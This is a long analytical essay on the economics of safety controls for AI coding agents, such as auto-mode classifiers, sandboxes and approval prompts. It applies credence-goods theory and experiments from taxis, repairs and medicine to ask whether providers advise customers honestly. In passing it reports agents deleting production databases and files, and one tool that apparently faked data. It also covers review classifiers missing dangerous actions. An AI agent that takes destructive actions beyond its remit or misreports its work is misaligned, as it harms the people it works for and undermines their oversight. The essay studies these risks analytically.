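Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, but even a disinterested collector couldn't calculate an accident rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without incident. Agents would be extremely dangerous if the 188 cases came from 10,000 sessions, but serious accidents would be very rare if they came from a billion.

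Without those totals, we can't tell from incident reports which control is safer. People had used approval prompts and written instructions for far longer than auto mode, which became available to every Claude Code user only in July 2026. We would therefore expect more reported failures of the older controls even if they were no worse. Successes are even harder to count. When a sandbox blocks an agent from opening a file, the agent gets an error message and tries something else, and this doesn't make the news.

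Counting a classifier's refusals doesn't solve this. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but some of those refusals may have been false alarms.

Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the 24 failures out of 25 and the leak through its own service, since both reflect badly on it. It reported them in a paper for engineers, but put the three successes in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Outsiders can't tell how many similar successes or failures Anthropic left out of either document.

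Press reports add further errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text in a public database of AI incidents, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an accident with Claude Code based on a Reddit post that its author had since deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* then retold TechRadar's story as established fact, although nobody has confirmed the accident. A count of articles would include this accident twice.

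Even when the facts of an incident are clear, the cause given can depend on who is describing it. After one of Amazon's AI tools reportedly deleted a hosting environment and caused a 13-hour outage, Amazon blamed human error, according to Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions*. One could blame the PocketOS deletion on Claude's decision, Cursor's safeguards, Railway's instant deletion or Crane's stored key. Each vendor has an obvious reason to emphasise causes other than its own product.

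Hindsight also makes fixed rules look better than they are. The danger of PocketOS keeping a key that could delete its live data is obvious now, but Crane writes that nobody there knew the key could do so. For every rule that would have prevented a known accident, there may be dozens that would have prevented nothing and blocked useful work, and those never appear in incident reports. This objection is strongest against narrow rules about particular commands. It is weaker against separate credentials for live systems, limits on which folders an agent can change, and a delay before permanent deletion, because engineers recommended all of these long before AI agents were in use.

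## How providers earn money and what that predicts

Companies that deploy agents get much of their advice about controls from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which earn more when customers use their models more. Economists have a well-developed theory of sellers who also advise their customers. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of a credence good, whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, even after the purchase. Repairs are the standard example. The theory sets out the conditions under which honest advice is profitable for such sellers, and these can be checked for AI providers.

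### The mechanic and the engine

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the example of a car that has stopped working. It needs either oil or a new engine, and a new engine would fix it either way. The mechanic can tell which it needs, but the driver learns only whether the car works afterwards. A dishonest mechanic could fit a new engine when oil would do (overtreatment), add oil when the car needs an engine (undertreatment), or add oil and charge for an engine (overcharging).

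If mechanics are liable for repairs that don't work, they can't profit from a repair too small to fix the car. If drivers can verify which repair they got, for instance by asking for the old parts, mechanics can't charge for one they didn't do. Mechanics will still want to sell engines if they earn more on them, but equal markups remove that temptation. Suppose oil costs a garage $20 and an engine $2,000. A garage that adds $50 to the price of oil and $500 to the price of an engine will recommend an engine to everyone. A garage that adds $50 to each earns the same either way, so it has no reason to lie. Drivers who know the costs can work out each garage's incentive from its prices, and will choose the garage with equal markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers then charge equal markups and advise honestly, provided that customers are alike and each stays with the expert who made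 the diagnosis.

These conditions hold poorly for agent controls. A provider earns nothing when a shop puts an `if` statement in its refund tool, but it can earn money on each model check it bills for. Customers don't know what a check costs to run, so they can't work out the markup. Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call buyers' knowledge of sellers' costs a very strong assumption.

A shop can test a fixed refund limit by trying to refund $51, but a token bill is much harder to verify. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a provider paid by the token can profit from misreporting how many tokens a model used, and that customers can't prove it. They don't accuse any provider of doing this. Even an accurate bill can be confusing. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asks why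 the reviewing model ran far more often in the past month than the models their company had chosen, and whether this counts as paid usage.

Bad advice about agent controls is also harder to notice than bad advice about car repairs. A driver whose car needed more work finds out when it won't start, but a weak control seems to work until it fails in an accident or an attack. And while a car still runs with an engine it didn't need, using a model to enforce a $50 refund limit costs more than using code and protects less.

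### Who pays when a control fails

The security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity results at least as much from bad incentives as from bad technology. For example, when a US customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. In *The Threat*, Anderson summarises the argument by saying that systems fail when one person guards them and another pays for the failure.

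A provider that chooses an agent's default settings is in Alice's position, and a customer whose database disappears is in Bob's. Software companies commonly limit their liability by contract. Dai's *Codex Pricing* cites an OpenAI estimate that Codex costs $100 to $200 per developer per month on average. If a contract capped damages at a year's fees, a customer paying $150 a month for one developer could recover at most $1,800, whatever the database was worth.

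The providers' own documents also leave most of the risk with the customer. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". OpenAI gives a similar warning about Auto-review, and its guide offers no compensation for a wrong approval. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* limits reviews of used credits to billing errors and confirmed unauthorised use, unless the law or a contract requires more. A customer whose agent spent credits wrecking a project would therefore probably not get even those credits back. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto whom Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic, accepts that "you're still responsible for what happens."

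Anderson also explained why software platforms often had weak security. Their makers were competing for developers, and compulsory security makes a developer's work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges or otherwise made the controls irrelevant. Competition for developers may also explain Claude Code's optional sandbox better than any wish to sell model checks. Anthropic would have a reason to keep the sandbox optional even if it had never built a classifier, because a sandbox that breaks a programmer's first package download could lose the company a customer, while the customer would bear most of the loss from not having a sandbox.

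### When the provider gains and the buyer loses

A simple calculation shows when a provider's advice will depart from the buyer's interest. Suppose the provider can recommend either model judgment or a stricter alternative, such as a sandbox with a person approving the exceptions. Six quantities matter, with the gains and losses measured against the stricter alternative:

- *m* is the provider's profit on each model check, and *N* is the number of checks.
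- *R* is what the provider earns, after computing costs, because the agent works unattended for longer.
- *D* is the buyer's extra expected loss from accidents and attacks, and the provider bears a share *s* of it.
- *B* is the buyer's benefit from saved time and extra work, after paying the provider.

```
The provider gains if   mN + R > sD
The buyer gains if           B > (1 − s)D
```

The provider will recommend model judgment against the buyer's interest when the first condition holds and the second fails, which happens when *D* lies in this range:

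```
B / (1 − s)  <  D  <  (mN + R) / s
```

If the provider bears none of the loss, *s* is zero, the range has no upper limit, and the provider profits from recommending model judgment however dangerous it is. As *s* rises, the range shrinks, and it disappears when the provider's share of the loss equals its share of the combined gain, (*mN* + *R*) / (*mN* + *R* + *B*). If *s* rises further, the provider advises against model judgment that would have benefited the buyer.

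If model judgment is safer than the alternative, *D* is negative and both sides gain, so there is no conflict. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers suggests that auto mode is safer than habitual clicking. The two sides' interests can conflict only when the alternative is safer than model judgment, as with a sandbox or an attentive reviewer.

### A million actions at list prices

Suppose a customer's agent takes one million actions and a model reviews 7.2 per cent of them, the share in OpenAI's snapshot of its own staff, for a total of 72,000 checks. Claude Code's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, which costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026). If each check reads 5,000 tokens and writes 100, it costs 1.1 cents.

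The agent itself uses far more tokens. Suppose it runs on Claude Opus 5 and, for each action, rereads 50,000 stored tokens at $0.50 per million, reads 1,000 new ones at $5 per million and writes 400 at $25 per million. Each action then costs 4 cents. Suppose also that the customer would have run only 800,000 actions if people had needed to approve the exceptions, so model judgment increased the number of actions by 25 per cent, to 1 million.

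| Source of revenue | Calculation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks | 72,000 × 1.1 cents | $792 |
| Extra work by the agent | 200,000 × 4 cents | $8,000 |

The extra work brings in about ten times as much as the checks. The token counts are guesses, but the extra work would bring in more even if they were far off. At these prices, the agent would need to do only about 2 per cent more work for the extra work to earn more than the checks.

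The result depends more on the sandbox, because the sandbox is the reason so few actions need review. If a classifier had to review half of all actions, the checks would bring in $5,500, or $11,000 if it reviewed every action. A provider that charged for checks would therefore have a financial reason to leave the sandbox off.

Suppose the provider keeps half of its revenue after computing costs, or about $4,400, and the buyer's benefit is $12,000. Suppose also that model judgment adds a one-in-twenty chance of destroying data worth $400,000, an expected loss of $20,000. If the buyer bears all of that loss, the provider gains about $4,400 by recommending model judgment and the buyer loses $8,000 on average. If the provider had to bear a quarter of the loss, its share would be $5,000, and it would lose about $600 on average by making the same recommendation.

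Most of the $8,000 comes from removing interruptions, and a sandbox can remove interruptions too. An agent that works all night in a sandbox uses as many tokens as one under a classifier. The provider loses revenue only from work that the sandbox blocks and from customers who find the sandbox too much trouble to set up. Revenue from longer runs therefore gives providers a strong reason to dislike approval prompts but only a weak one to prefer models to fixed limits.

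### Giving the checks away

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it warned that the feature might slightly increase token use and cost. On 7 August, a week before auto mode became the default, the company stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens used by auto mode's classifier. Anthropic said it planned to do the same for Enterprise customers, API customers and those using Claude through cloud services. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, dates that wider change to 19 September.

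According to Anthropic's own documentation, there is no separate charge when Anthropic's server reviews the actions as part of the session. But if the server can't do so, for example because a customer's network gateway strips out the results, Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, and these count as usage on Enterprise and pay-by-use accounts. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains that Auto-review's checks are also free for customers who sign in with a ChatGPT account.

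Where checks are free, *m* is negative because the provider pays for the computing. This largely rules out selling checks as a motive for recommending model judgment, but the provider could still have another financial motive. In the example, it would give away $792 of checks to earn $8,000 from extra work.

In the announcement that ended the charge, Anthropic also reported that people who used auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests than people who didn't, among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted it. Anthropic described no adjustment for other differences between the two groups, and programmers who are keen to try a new mode may well have submitted more code already. Pull requests also don't measure token use, which may have risen by more or less than 25 per cent. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, but this doesn't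 show how much more work it does.

Even if auto mode caused the whole 25 per cent, the figure wouldn't show that Anthropic had put revenue ahead of its customers. A customer who gets more finished work also benefits, so *B* rises with *R*. The conflict depends on *D*, which neither figure measures.

When checks are free, providers have a different temptation: to spend less on each one than the customer's safety warrants. Dulleck and Kerschbamer would call this undertreatment. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at judging risk, but at launch Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with its reasoning set to low. Anthropic's default classifier isn't its strongest model either. Both companies have a good reason for these choices, since a slow check delays the agent. Still, customers can't easily tell whether a provider is spending too little.

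A provider that pays for the checks also has a reason to replace some of them with fixed rules. When a customer's reviewing model gets too many requests, OpenAI's advice is to "fix the boundary first" by adding the folders the customer uses to the sandbox and writing narrow rules for safe commands. By November, Anthropic had stopped sending `rm -rf ~`, the command that deletes a user's home folder, to the classifier by default. A fixed rule now blocks automatic approval of the command. Both measures are also good for safety, so we can't tell from them whether cost or safety was the motive.

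### Subscriptions, credits and oil changes

How much a provider earns from longer runs depends on how the customer pays. Customers billed by the token pay for every extra hour of work. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so extra work costs the provider money until the subscriber reaches the plan's limit. After that, the subscriber may upgrade or buy more usage. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes how OpenAI began selling credits so that Codex users could carry on past their limits. OpenAI prices this usage by the token, and some customers can turn on automatic top-ups.

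Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers first, although it earns the least from them when the model does extra work. Customers who pay by use got the new default later, and Anthropic said the delay gave administrators time to review the change. A company seeking immediate token revenue would probably have started with those customers. This is only modest evidence against that motive, because heavy subscribers do reach their limits and large companies would have objected most to a sudden change.

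Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made the best-known version of the commercial argument in August 2026. His *What Comes After Tokenmaxxing?* criticises the idea that people and companies should use as many tokens as possible. He writes that companies selling tokens have a financial incentive to encourage this, and that some leading labs have taught customers how to use more tokens and run more agents in parallel. He compares token sellers to garages that recommend an oil change every 3,000 miles, far more often than most cars need, and to toothpaste adverts that show a long strip on the brush when a pea-sized amount is enough.

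Ng's oil change analogy describes a clear case of overtreatment. He thinks tokens are useful, as oil changes are, and objects only to advice to use too many. He discusses how much customers use agents but not how they should control them. His argument therefore supports the suspicion that providers want longer runs, but it gives little support to the claim that providers prefer a classifier to a sandbox.

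Ng also advises developers to design their software so that they can switch providers, advice that is "hard for any model provider to give". Anderson cites a result from network economics that explains why: a company's customer base should be worth what it would cost all those customers to switch. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* (2026) argues that AI labs are moving from selling models to selling products built on them, and that this could lock in business customers.

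Controls can make it harder to switch providers. A shop that relies on one provider's classifier would have to test another's before moving, whereas a refund limit in the shop's own code works with any provider's model. But fixed rules can also be specific to one provider's product, as those in Claude Code's settings are. Lock-in therefore gives a provider a reason to keep controls inside its own product, whether they are models or rules.

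Customers seem able to economise so far. Fortune (2026), citing data from the spending platform Ramp, reports that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 per cent to 45 per cent in roughly a month. Some customers may have moved to cheaper models from the same provider, so the figures don't measure how easily they could leave that provider.

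### Reputation, bills and impatient programmers

Damage to their reputation makes providers bear some losses that their contracts don't require them to cover. According to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February, and together with enterprise customers it accounts for over half of Anthropic's revenue. A few widely reported disasters could cost Anthropic far more than it would gain from slightly longer runs.

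In the calculation above, a threat to future sales has the same effect as a higher *s*, but only when a failure becomes public and people blame the provider. A password leak that nobody notices does not harm a provider's reputation. After the PocketOS deletion, people could blame any of several companies.

Business customers are also paying attention to what AI costs them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that tokenmaxxing raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI but faded as other companies realised it wasn't necessarily their best strategy. In a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), 40 per cent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change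 The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises customers to resist long contracts and find out where they are exposed to rising usage charges. This pressure discourages wasted tokens more than risk, because customers are billed every month but may never experience a disaster.

Customers also want model judgment for their own reasons. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, began building a similar tool. The prototype sent each pending action to a small model, which approved routine actions and passed sensitive ones to a person through Slack. About 90 per cent of actions went through automatically. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out, and has since left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

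Nuro doesn't sell tokens, so a provider's commercial interest can't explain why its engineer wanted a model to review actions. This is good evidence of customer demand for model review, even though Anthropic chose which customers to feature. Zhou's design was more cautious than the product that replaced it, because a person decided every sensitive action. Nuro's engineers still use fixed rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

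### Predictions that could separate the two accounts

Providers may have removed approval prompts because longer runs earn them more (the incentive account) or because customers were tired of the prompts (the demand account). We would expect fewer prompts and free checks under either account, so neither fact is evidence for one over the other. The two accounts lead to different predictions when a design would save the customer money or trouble but reduce the provider's revenue, or when the provider's share of the losses changes.

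| Situation | Incentive account | Demand account |
|---|---|---|
| One question at the start would avoid wasted work | The agent usually starts without asking | The agent asks |
| An unattended run stops making progress | It continues until it reaches a spending limit | It stops early by default |
| The provider becomes liable for more of the losses | Defaults become stricter | Defaults stay much the same |
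| A toolmaker pays for tokens but charges customers a flat fee | It keeps runs short and asks more questions | It removes prompts as providers did |

The evidence on the first prediction slightly favours the incentive account. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, even though Claude Code did much better in Yang and colleagues' tests when the request stated its limits. But the reason might also be that impatient customers prefer an agent that starts at once. Comparing subscribers with customers who pay by use would be more informative, because wasted work costs the provider money when the customer subscribes and earns it money when the customer pays by use. If agents avoided questions only for customers who pay by use, revenue would be the likely reason.

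Anthropic's change to unattended runs is similarly ambiguous. These runs now continue after repeated refusals instead of ending. This allows more token use, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight usually wants the work finished by morning.

Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, are an exception and still start in manual approval. HIPAA can make a company that handles patient records on a hospital's behalf directly liable for some failures, so the incentive account predicts this stricter default. But hospitals are also unusually cautious customers, which would explain it equally well. A clearer case would be an ordinary software company whose contract made the provider pay for damage done by actions the provider's classifier had approved.

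Toolmakers that charge a flat fee would provide the best test, because their customers also dislike permission prompts but every extra token reduces their profit. If these toolmakers also let a model approve actions and encourage long runs, customer demand is probably the main explanation. If they instead turn on sandboxes by default and have the agent settle the limits before it starts, how providers are paid would be a much more likely explanation for the providers' different choices.

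## Research on sellers who advise and on procurement

Economists have tested how sellers treat customers who know less than they do, mainly with taxi rides, repairs and medical care. They typically change one thing, such as how much the customer seems to know or who is paying, and measure how the bill changes. AI providers differ from taxi drivers in many ways, but these experiments can show how often sellers act on an incentive, which price lists can't.

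### Detours in Athens

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues had three young men take taxis across Athens in July 2010, leaving the same stand a minute or two apart for the same destination. One gave the address in Greek and said nothing more. Another gave it in Greek and added that he didn't know the city. The third said the same in English. Each man carried a hidden GPS logger, which let the researchers compare the routes and calculate the correct fare.

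The researchers estimated that a taxi driver earned about 37 cents a minute after fuel on a longer, faster-moving detour, compared with 16 cents a minute in a traffic jam. Drivers who leased their taxis paid a fixed amount per shift, so they also kept the whole fare.

Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, reports on a study of 348 taxi rides. Drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long, on average, as those for apparent locals. They overcharged about one in five of the English speakers, who presumably didn't know the fare rules, but only about 5 per cent of the Greek speakers. Most drivers gave honest service and charged the right amount.

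The published version of *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) found no effect of passengers' apparent income on cheating, although the first 174 rides had suggested that drivers also cheated richer passengers more. Drivers seem to have responded to passengers' knowledge rather than their wealth.

The researchers chose taxis partly because an unnecessary detour has few innocent explanations. A mechanic who replaces a part too early may be dishonest, incompetent or cautious. The same explanations could apply to a provider that recommends a classifier where a fixed rule would do, so its motives are harder to judge than a taxi driver's. The Athens study therefore measures something close to bad faith, but a provider could give biased advice in good faith.

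Sellers also charge more when somebody else is paying. *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* (Riley, 2017) describes a later study of 400 taxi rides in Athens, in which drivers were much more likely to overcharge passengers whose fare another person was covering. In a field experiment on computer repairs, shops charged about €70 on average, but over 80 per cent more when they knew that an insurer would reimburse the customer. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and inflated working time.

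Many programmers who use coding agents are in a similar position. Turning off approval prompts is convenient for them, but their employers pay for the tokens and would bear most of the cost of a deleted database. A provider that designs its product to please users will tend to give less weight to their employers' costs, even if it cheats no one. Companies can limit token spending with budgets, but they can't tell from a budget that an agent has been running with too much access.

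### The customer who guesses wrong

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether customers could protect themselves by doing some research first. They loosened the memory modules in working laptops and took them to German repair shops. A technician who opens the laptop can see the fault at once and fix it by pushing the modules back in. The laptop beeps when it fails to start, and websites list two possible causes for that pattern of beeps, the memory (correct) and the main board (incorrect).

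| What the customer told the shop | Average bill |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | €38 |
| It might be the memory (correct) | €45 |
| It might be the main board (wrong) | €67 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €87 |

The figure for the main board leaves out one bill of €450, which would raise the average to €85. The correct guess didn't lower the bill, and the researchers estimate that the wrong one raised it by about 76 per cent. They later surveyed 30 shops, and 26 said the wrong guess shouldn't have made the job any longer. Shops claimed services unrelated to the fault in 22 per cent of cases after a wrong guess or a high price limit, compared with 7 per cent otherwise. The low price limit gave little protection, because about a third of the shops charged more than €50 anyway.

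A manager who asks an AI provider for "an AI guardrail" to stop excessive refunds is like a laptop owner who tells the repairer that the main board is at fault. The seller has little reason to say that an `if` statement would work better. But an engineer can check by writing the rule and trying to refund $51, so the finding applies much better to people who buy agents after reading about them than to people who build them.

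Expert buyers seem to fare better in medicine. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier or less willing to have surgery, which could explain part of the gap. Expertise in one field also doesn't always transfer to another. A good web developer can check a refund rule but may not know how often a classifier misses a disguised attempt to copy passwords.

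### Doctors who sell the medicine

Doctors are a better comparison than taxi drivers for a company whose engineers sincerely believe in what they sell, because taxi drivers know when they are taking a detour. In Japan, many doctors both prescribe and sell drugs. Dulleck and colleagues describe a 2007 study by the economist Toshiaki Iizuka, which found that these doctors' prescriptions responded to differences in the profit on each drug, even after accounting for patients' health. Studies of US insurance programmes similarly found that the frequency of caesarean sections varied with how much more the programme paid for them than for ordinary deliveries.

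Probably few of these doctors thought they were defrauding patients. When several treatments are defensible, a small financial difference can affect which one seems best. Choosing between a classifier and a sandbox for a coding agent often leaves similar room for judgment, but enforcing a $50 refund limit leaves very little.

The medical evidence concerns the profit on each treatment, and a doctor who lost money on a drug would prescribe less of it. Where providers offer model checks for free, the evidence therefore suggests a bias towards longer runs or more expensive models. It suggests a bias towards classifiers only where they lead to longer runs.

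One remedy is to have one person diagnose and another treat. Dulleck and colleagues mention research on coronary artery disease which found that combining diagnosis with treatment raised costs but also led to better health under some conditions. A specialist who treats a disease learns things that help with diagnosis. Similarly, Anthropic knows more than an outside consultant about how its classifier fails, because it has the incident log. A customer who wants independent advice on controls would do well to get it from somebody who sells neither models nor policy engines, and to ask the provider for its failure data.

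More competition doesn't reliably protect patients from unnecessary treatment. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* contrasts findings from Taiwan and Japan. In Taiwan, unnecessary treatment fell as the number of doctors in a speciality grew, apparently because they competed on quality. In Japan, hospitals did more scans to recover the cost of their MRI scanners when more local hospitals owned them. AI providers also have expensive equipment to pay for, though filling idle capacity is a weaker motive when demand for computing is high.

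### Liability worked, but proof of service did not

Researchers can rarely change the rules of a real market, so Dulleck and colleagues built small markets in a laboratory. They recruited 936 people to act as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a minor or a serious problem, and only the seller could find out which. The expensive service fixed both kinds of problem. The cheap one fixed only minor problems, so a buyer with a serious problem who got it paid and still had the problem.

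The researchers tested the theory's two safeguards separately and together. Liability prevented sellers from providing a service too small to fix the problem, and verifiability prevented them from charging for a service they hadn't provided. The theory predicted that either safeguard would be enough, as long as the buyer could see the prices.

| Safeguard | Share of possible gains that buyers and sellers achieved | Serious problems given the cheap service |
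|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 84% | Not allowed |
| Both | 81% | Not allowed |

Verifiability failed because only about 4 per cent of sellers' price choices had the equal markups that theory predicted. The most common prices were 6 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one. The expensive service cost 4 more to provide, so sellers charging these prices made more money from the cheap one. Under verifiability alone, sellers who did charge equal markups still gave the expensive service to 40 per cent of buyers with minor problems, although they gained nothing by it.

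This is a reason to doubt that transparent bills will keep AI providers honest. A detailed invoice can show that a model reviewed 72,000 actions, but not whether the customer needed a model for them or whether a cheap model was good enough.

The result for liability is partly built into the experiment, because the rules made it impossible for sellers to leave a serious problem unsolved. In real life, a customer must show that a control failed and that the provider was at fault, and the PocketOS case shows how many other companies could be blamed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a guarantee that the seller can't escape than for a right to sue. The nearest equivalent for agents would be a contract under which the provider automatically pays for damage from any action its classifier approved.

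Undertreatment was the main problem in these markets. Overtreatment was rare, at 2 to 6 per cent, because the usual prices made the cheap service more profitable. Undertreatment may also be the better description for coding agents, although people who suspect AI providers of bias mostly worry about overtreatment, meaning models sold where code would do. A user who needs both a sandbox and a classifier but gets only the classifier, which is easier to supply, finds out about the gap only when something goes wrong.

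Even with no safeguards, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, as did 16 per cent of those under verifiability alone. An incentive makes bad advice more common across many sellers, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular one. Only a few companies train leading models, so the average behaviour of taxi drivers or laboratory sellers can't establish that Anthropic or OpenAI gives biased advice, though it does give customers good reason to ask for evidence.

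### Reputation, ratings and second opinions

Anthropic and OpenAI have reputations to protect, but reputation had little effect in the laboratory. In the market with no safeguards, buyers who could recognise sellers they had dealt with before traded in 63 per cent of possible cases, compared with 45 per cent for buyers who couldn't. Recognising sellers made no significant difference in the other markets. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market work better, because sellers still often provided too little.

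These buyers knew only their own history with a seller. Real customers can also read other people's reviews, and in the repair market this helped. Kerschbamer and colleagues took their laptops to the 58 computer repair shops in Berlin with at least three online reviews. Shops rated above the median charged €43 on average, and shops below it charged €60. Customers couldn't tell whether a shop had overcharged them, and their reviews dealt mostly with friendliness and whether the repair worked. But the friendlier shops were also more honest. The pattern reversed for reviews that the website Yelp had marked as less reliable, where shops with more positive reviews charged more.

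Reviews of coding agents are probably a worse guide to safety than reviews of repairers are to honesty. A friendly repairer may well be honest, but an agent that interrupts users less often isn't necessarily safer. Users will notice every day that they see fewer prompts, but they might never notice that the agent has no sandbox. Reports by security researchers should be more useful than star ratings, if buyers read them.

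Kerschbamer and colleagues summarise two field experiments in which sellers behaved little better when customers mentioned a second opinion. In one, a patient told dentists that he had put his X-ray on a website and was waiting for other dentists' advice. Unnecessary treatment fell slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. In the other, customers told German computer shops that they had already visited another expert, but the shops didn't charge less or repair more of the computers. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that sellers saw such customers as likely to accept the next offer, because visiting a third shop takes time and probably wouldn't save much more.

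Both experiments tested whether *mentioning* another opinion changes a seller's behaviour, so they don't show that the other opinion is useless to the customer. Buyers of agent controls can easily collect opinions because the main companies publish their advice, and they can choose advisers whose interests conflict with each other. If a company that sells classifiers and one that sells policy engines both recommend a sandbox, neither company's interest in selling its own product explains the recommendation. Agreement between two AI providers about the merits of model review is much weaker evidence, because they share a commercial interest.

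### A year without an accident

AI customers have an advantage over taxi passengers because they use the product every day and can learn from experience. How much they learn depends on how often the product visibly fails.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, gave participants tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Participants with no information about quality relied on AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad ones were common. They improved only slightly over the rounds, even though they saw the result of each decision. However, they were choosing from a large market, so they could learn little about the next system from one bad experience. A company that uses the same coding agent for a year has a better chance to learn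 how good it is.

But that chance is still small if the failures that matter are rare. Suppose a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which one on average is seriously dangerous. The company is choosing between two reviewing models, one that misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions and one that misses 5 per cent.

| | 10% miss rate | 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions let through in a year, on average | 1.2 | 0.6 |
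| Chance of a year with none | 30% | 55% |
| Misses in a test with 200 dangerous actions, on average | 20 | 10 |

After a year without incidents, the company would have little idea which model it had, because such a year is less than twice as likely with the better model as with the worse one. Such years are common even with the worse model, and managers who have had one will naturally conclude that their controls work. The company could usually tell the two models apart in an afternoon by running a test with 200 planted actions, provided none of them could do real damage.

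Engineers can run such a test, which is probably the biggest difference between them and the customers in the field experiments. A taxi passenger can't order 200 rides to check a driver. However, the engineers have to think of the dangerous actions themselves and will tend to include the ones they already worry about, while an attacker will look for the others. Engineers may not need many cases for a fixed rule, since a few tests on either side of $50 and a check for other ways to pay out money cover most of what can go wrong.

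Erlei and colleagues also tested what happens when sellers must publish information. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which indicated how well its accuracy would hold up elsewhere. Showing participants only the accuracy score helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones, though it helped less when bad systems were very common. When participants saw both scores, they avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and lost about 20 per cent of what they could have earned.

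A published miss rate, like the accuracy score on its own, can mislead a buyer. Auto mode missed far more on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks than in Anthropic's sample, so a buyer who saw only Anthropic's figure could choose well for work like Anthropic's but badly for vague clean-up jobs.

In theory, if customers can check the results and publishing costs nothing, all but the worst sellers should publish voluntarily, because staying silent makes a seller look bad. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that in practice sellers often publish only what flatters them or make the rest hard to understand. Compulsory disclosure has a better record, but it can distort behaviour. Restaurants improved their hygiene when they had to display their inspection grades. Hospital report cards influenced patients' choices but also encouraged hospitals and doctors to avoid risky patients. If regulators required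 providers to publish their classifiers' miss rates, providers would similarly have a reason to tune the classifiers to the official test.

### Seven cities and their vendors

Public bodies are useful to study because they buy nearly all their AI and have to follow written procedures. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities. Five of the cities couldn't develop AI themselves. Interviews can show where sellers gain influence, but they can't measure how much a better buyer would have saved or how many failures a stricter rule would have prevented.

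Some of that influence comes before a city has decided what it wants. Sales representatives used demonstrations that worked like pitches to teach city staff what AI could do. In one chatbot purchase, nobody raised the risk that it would give false answers. A city that learns about a technology this way can easily write its requirements around the seller's product, even without corruption. The same could happen with agents. If a company copies "a model must review every action" from one provider's documentation into its requirements, it rules out a product that relies on a sandbox, perhaps without comparing the two.

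Most AI purchases in the study didn't involve a formal list of requirements. Cities let employees use a purchasing card for products below a price limit, on the assumption that expensive purchases are the risky ones. Free tools, subscriptions and donations often fell below that limit, and in some cities the technology department found out about them only afterwards. Cities also joined contracts that other governments had already negotiated, usually without adding their own terms.

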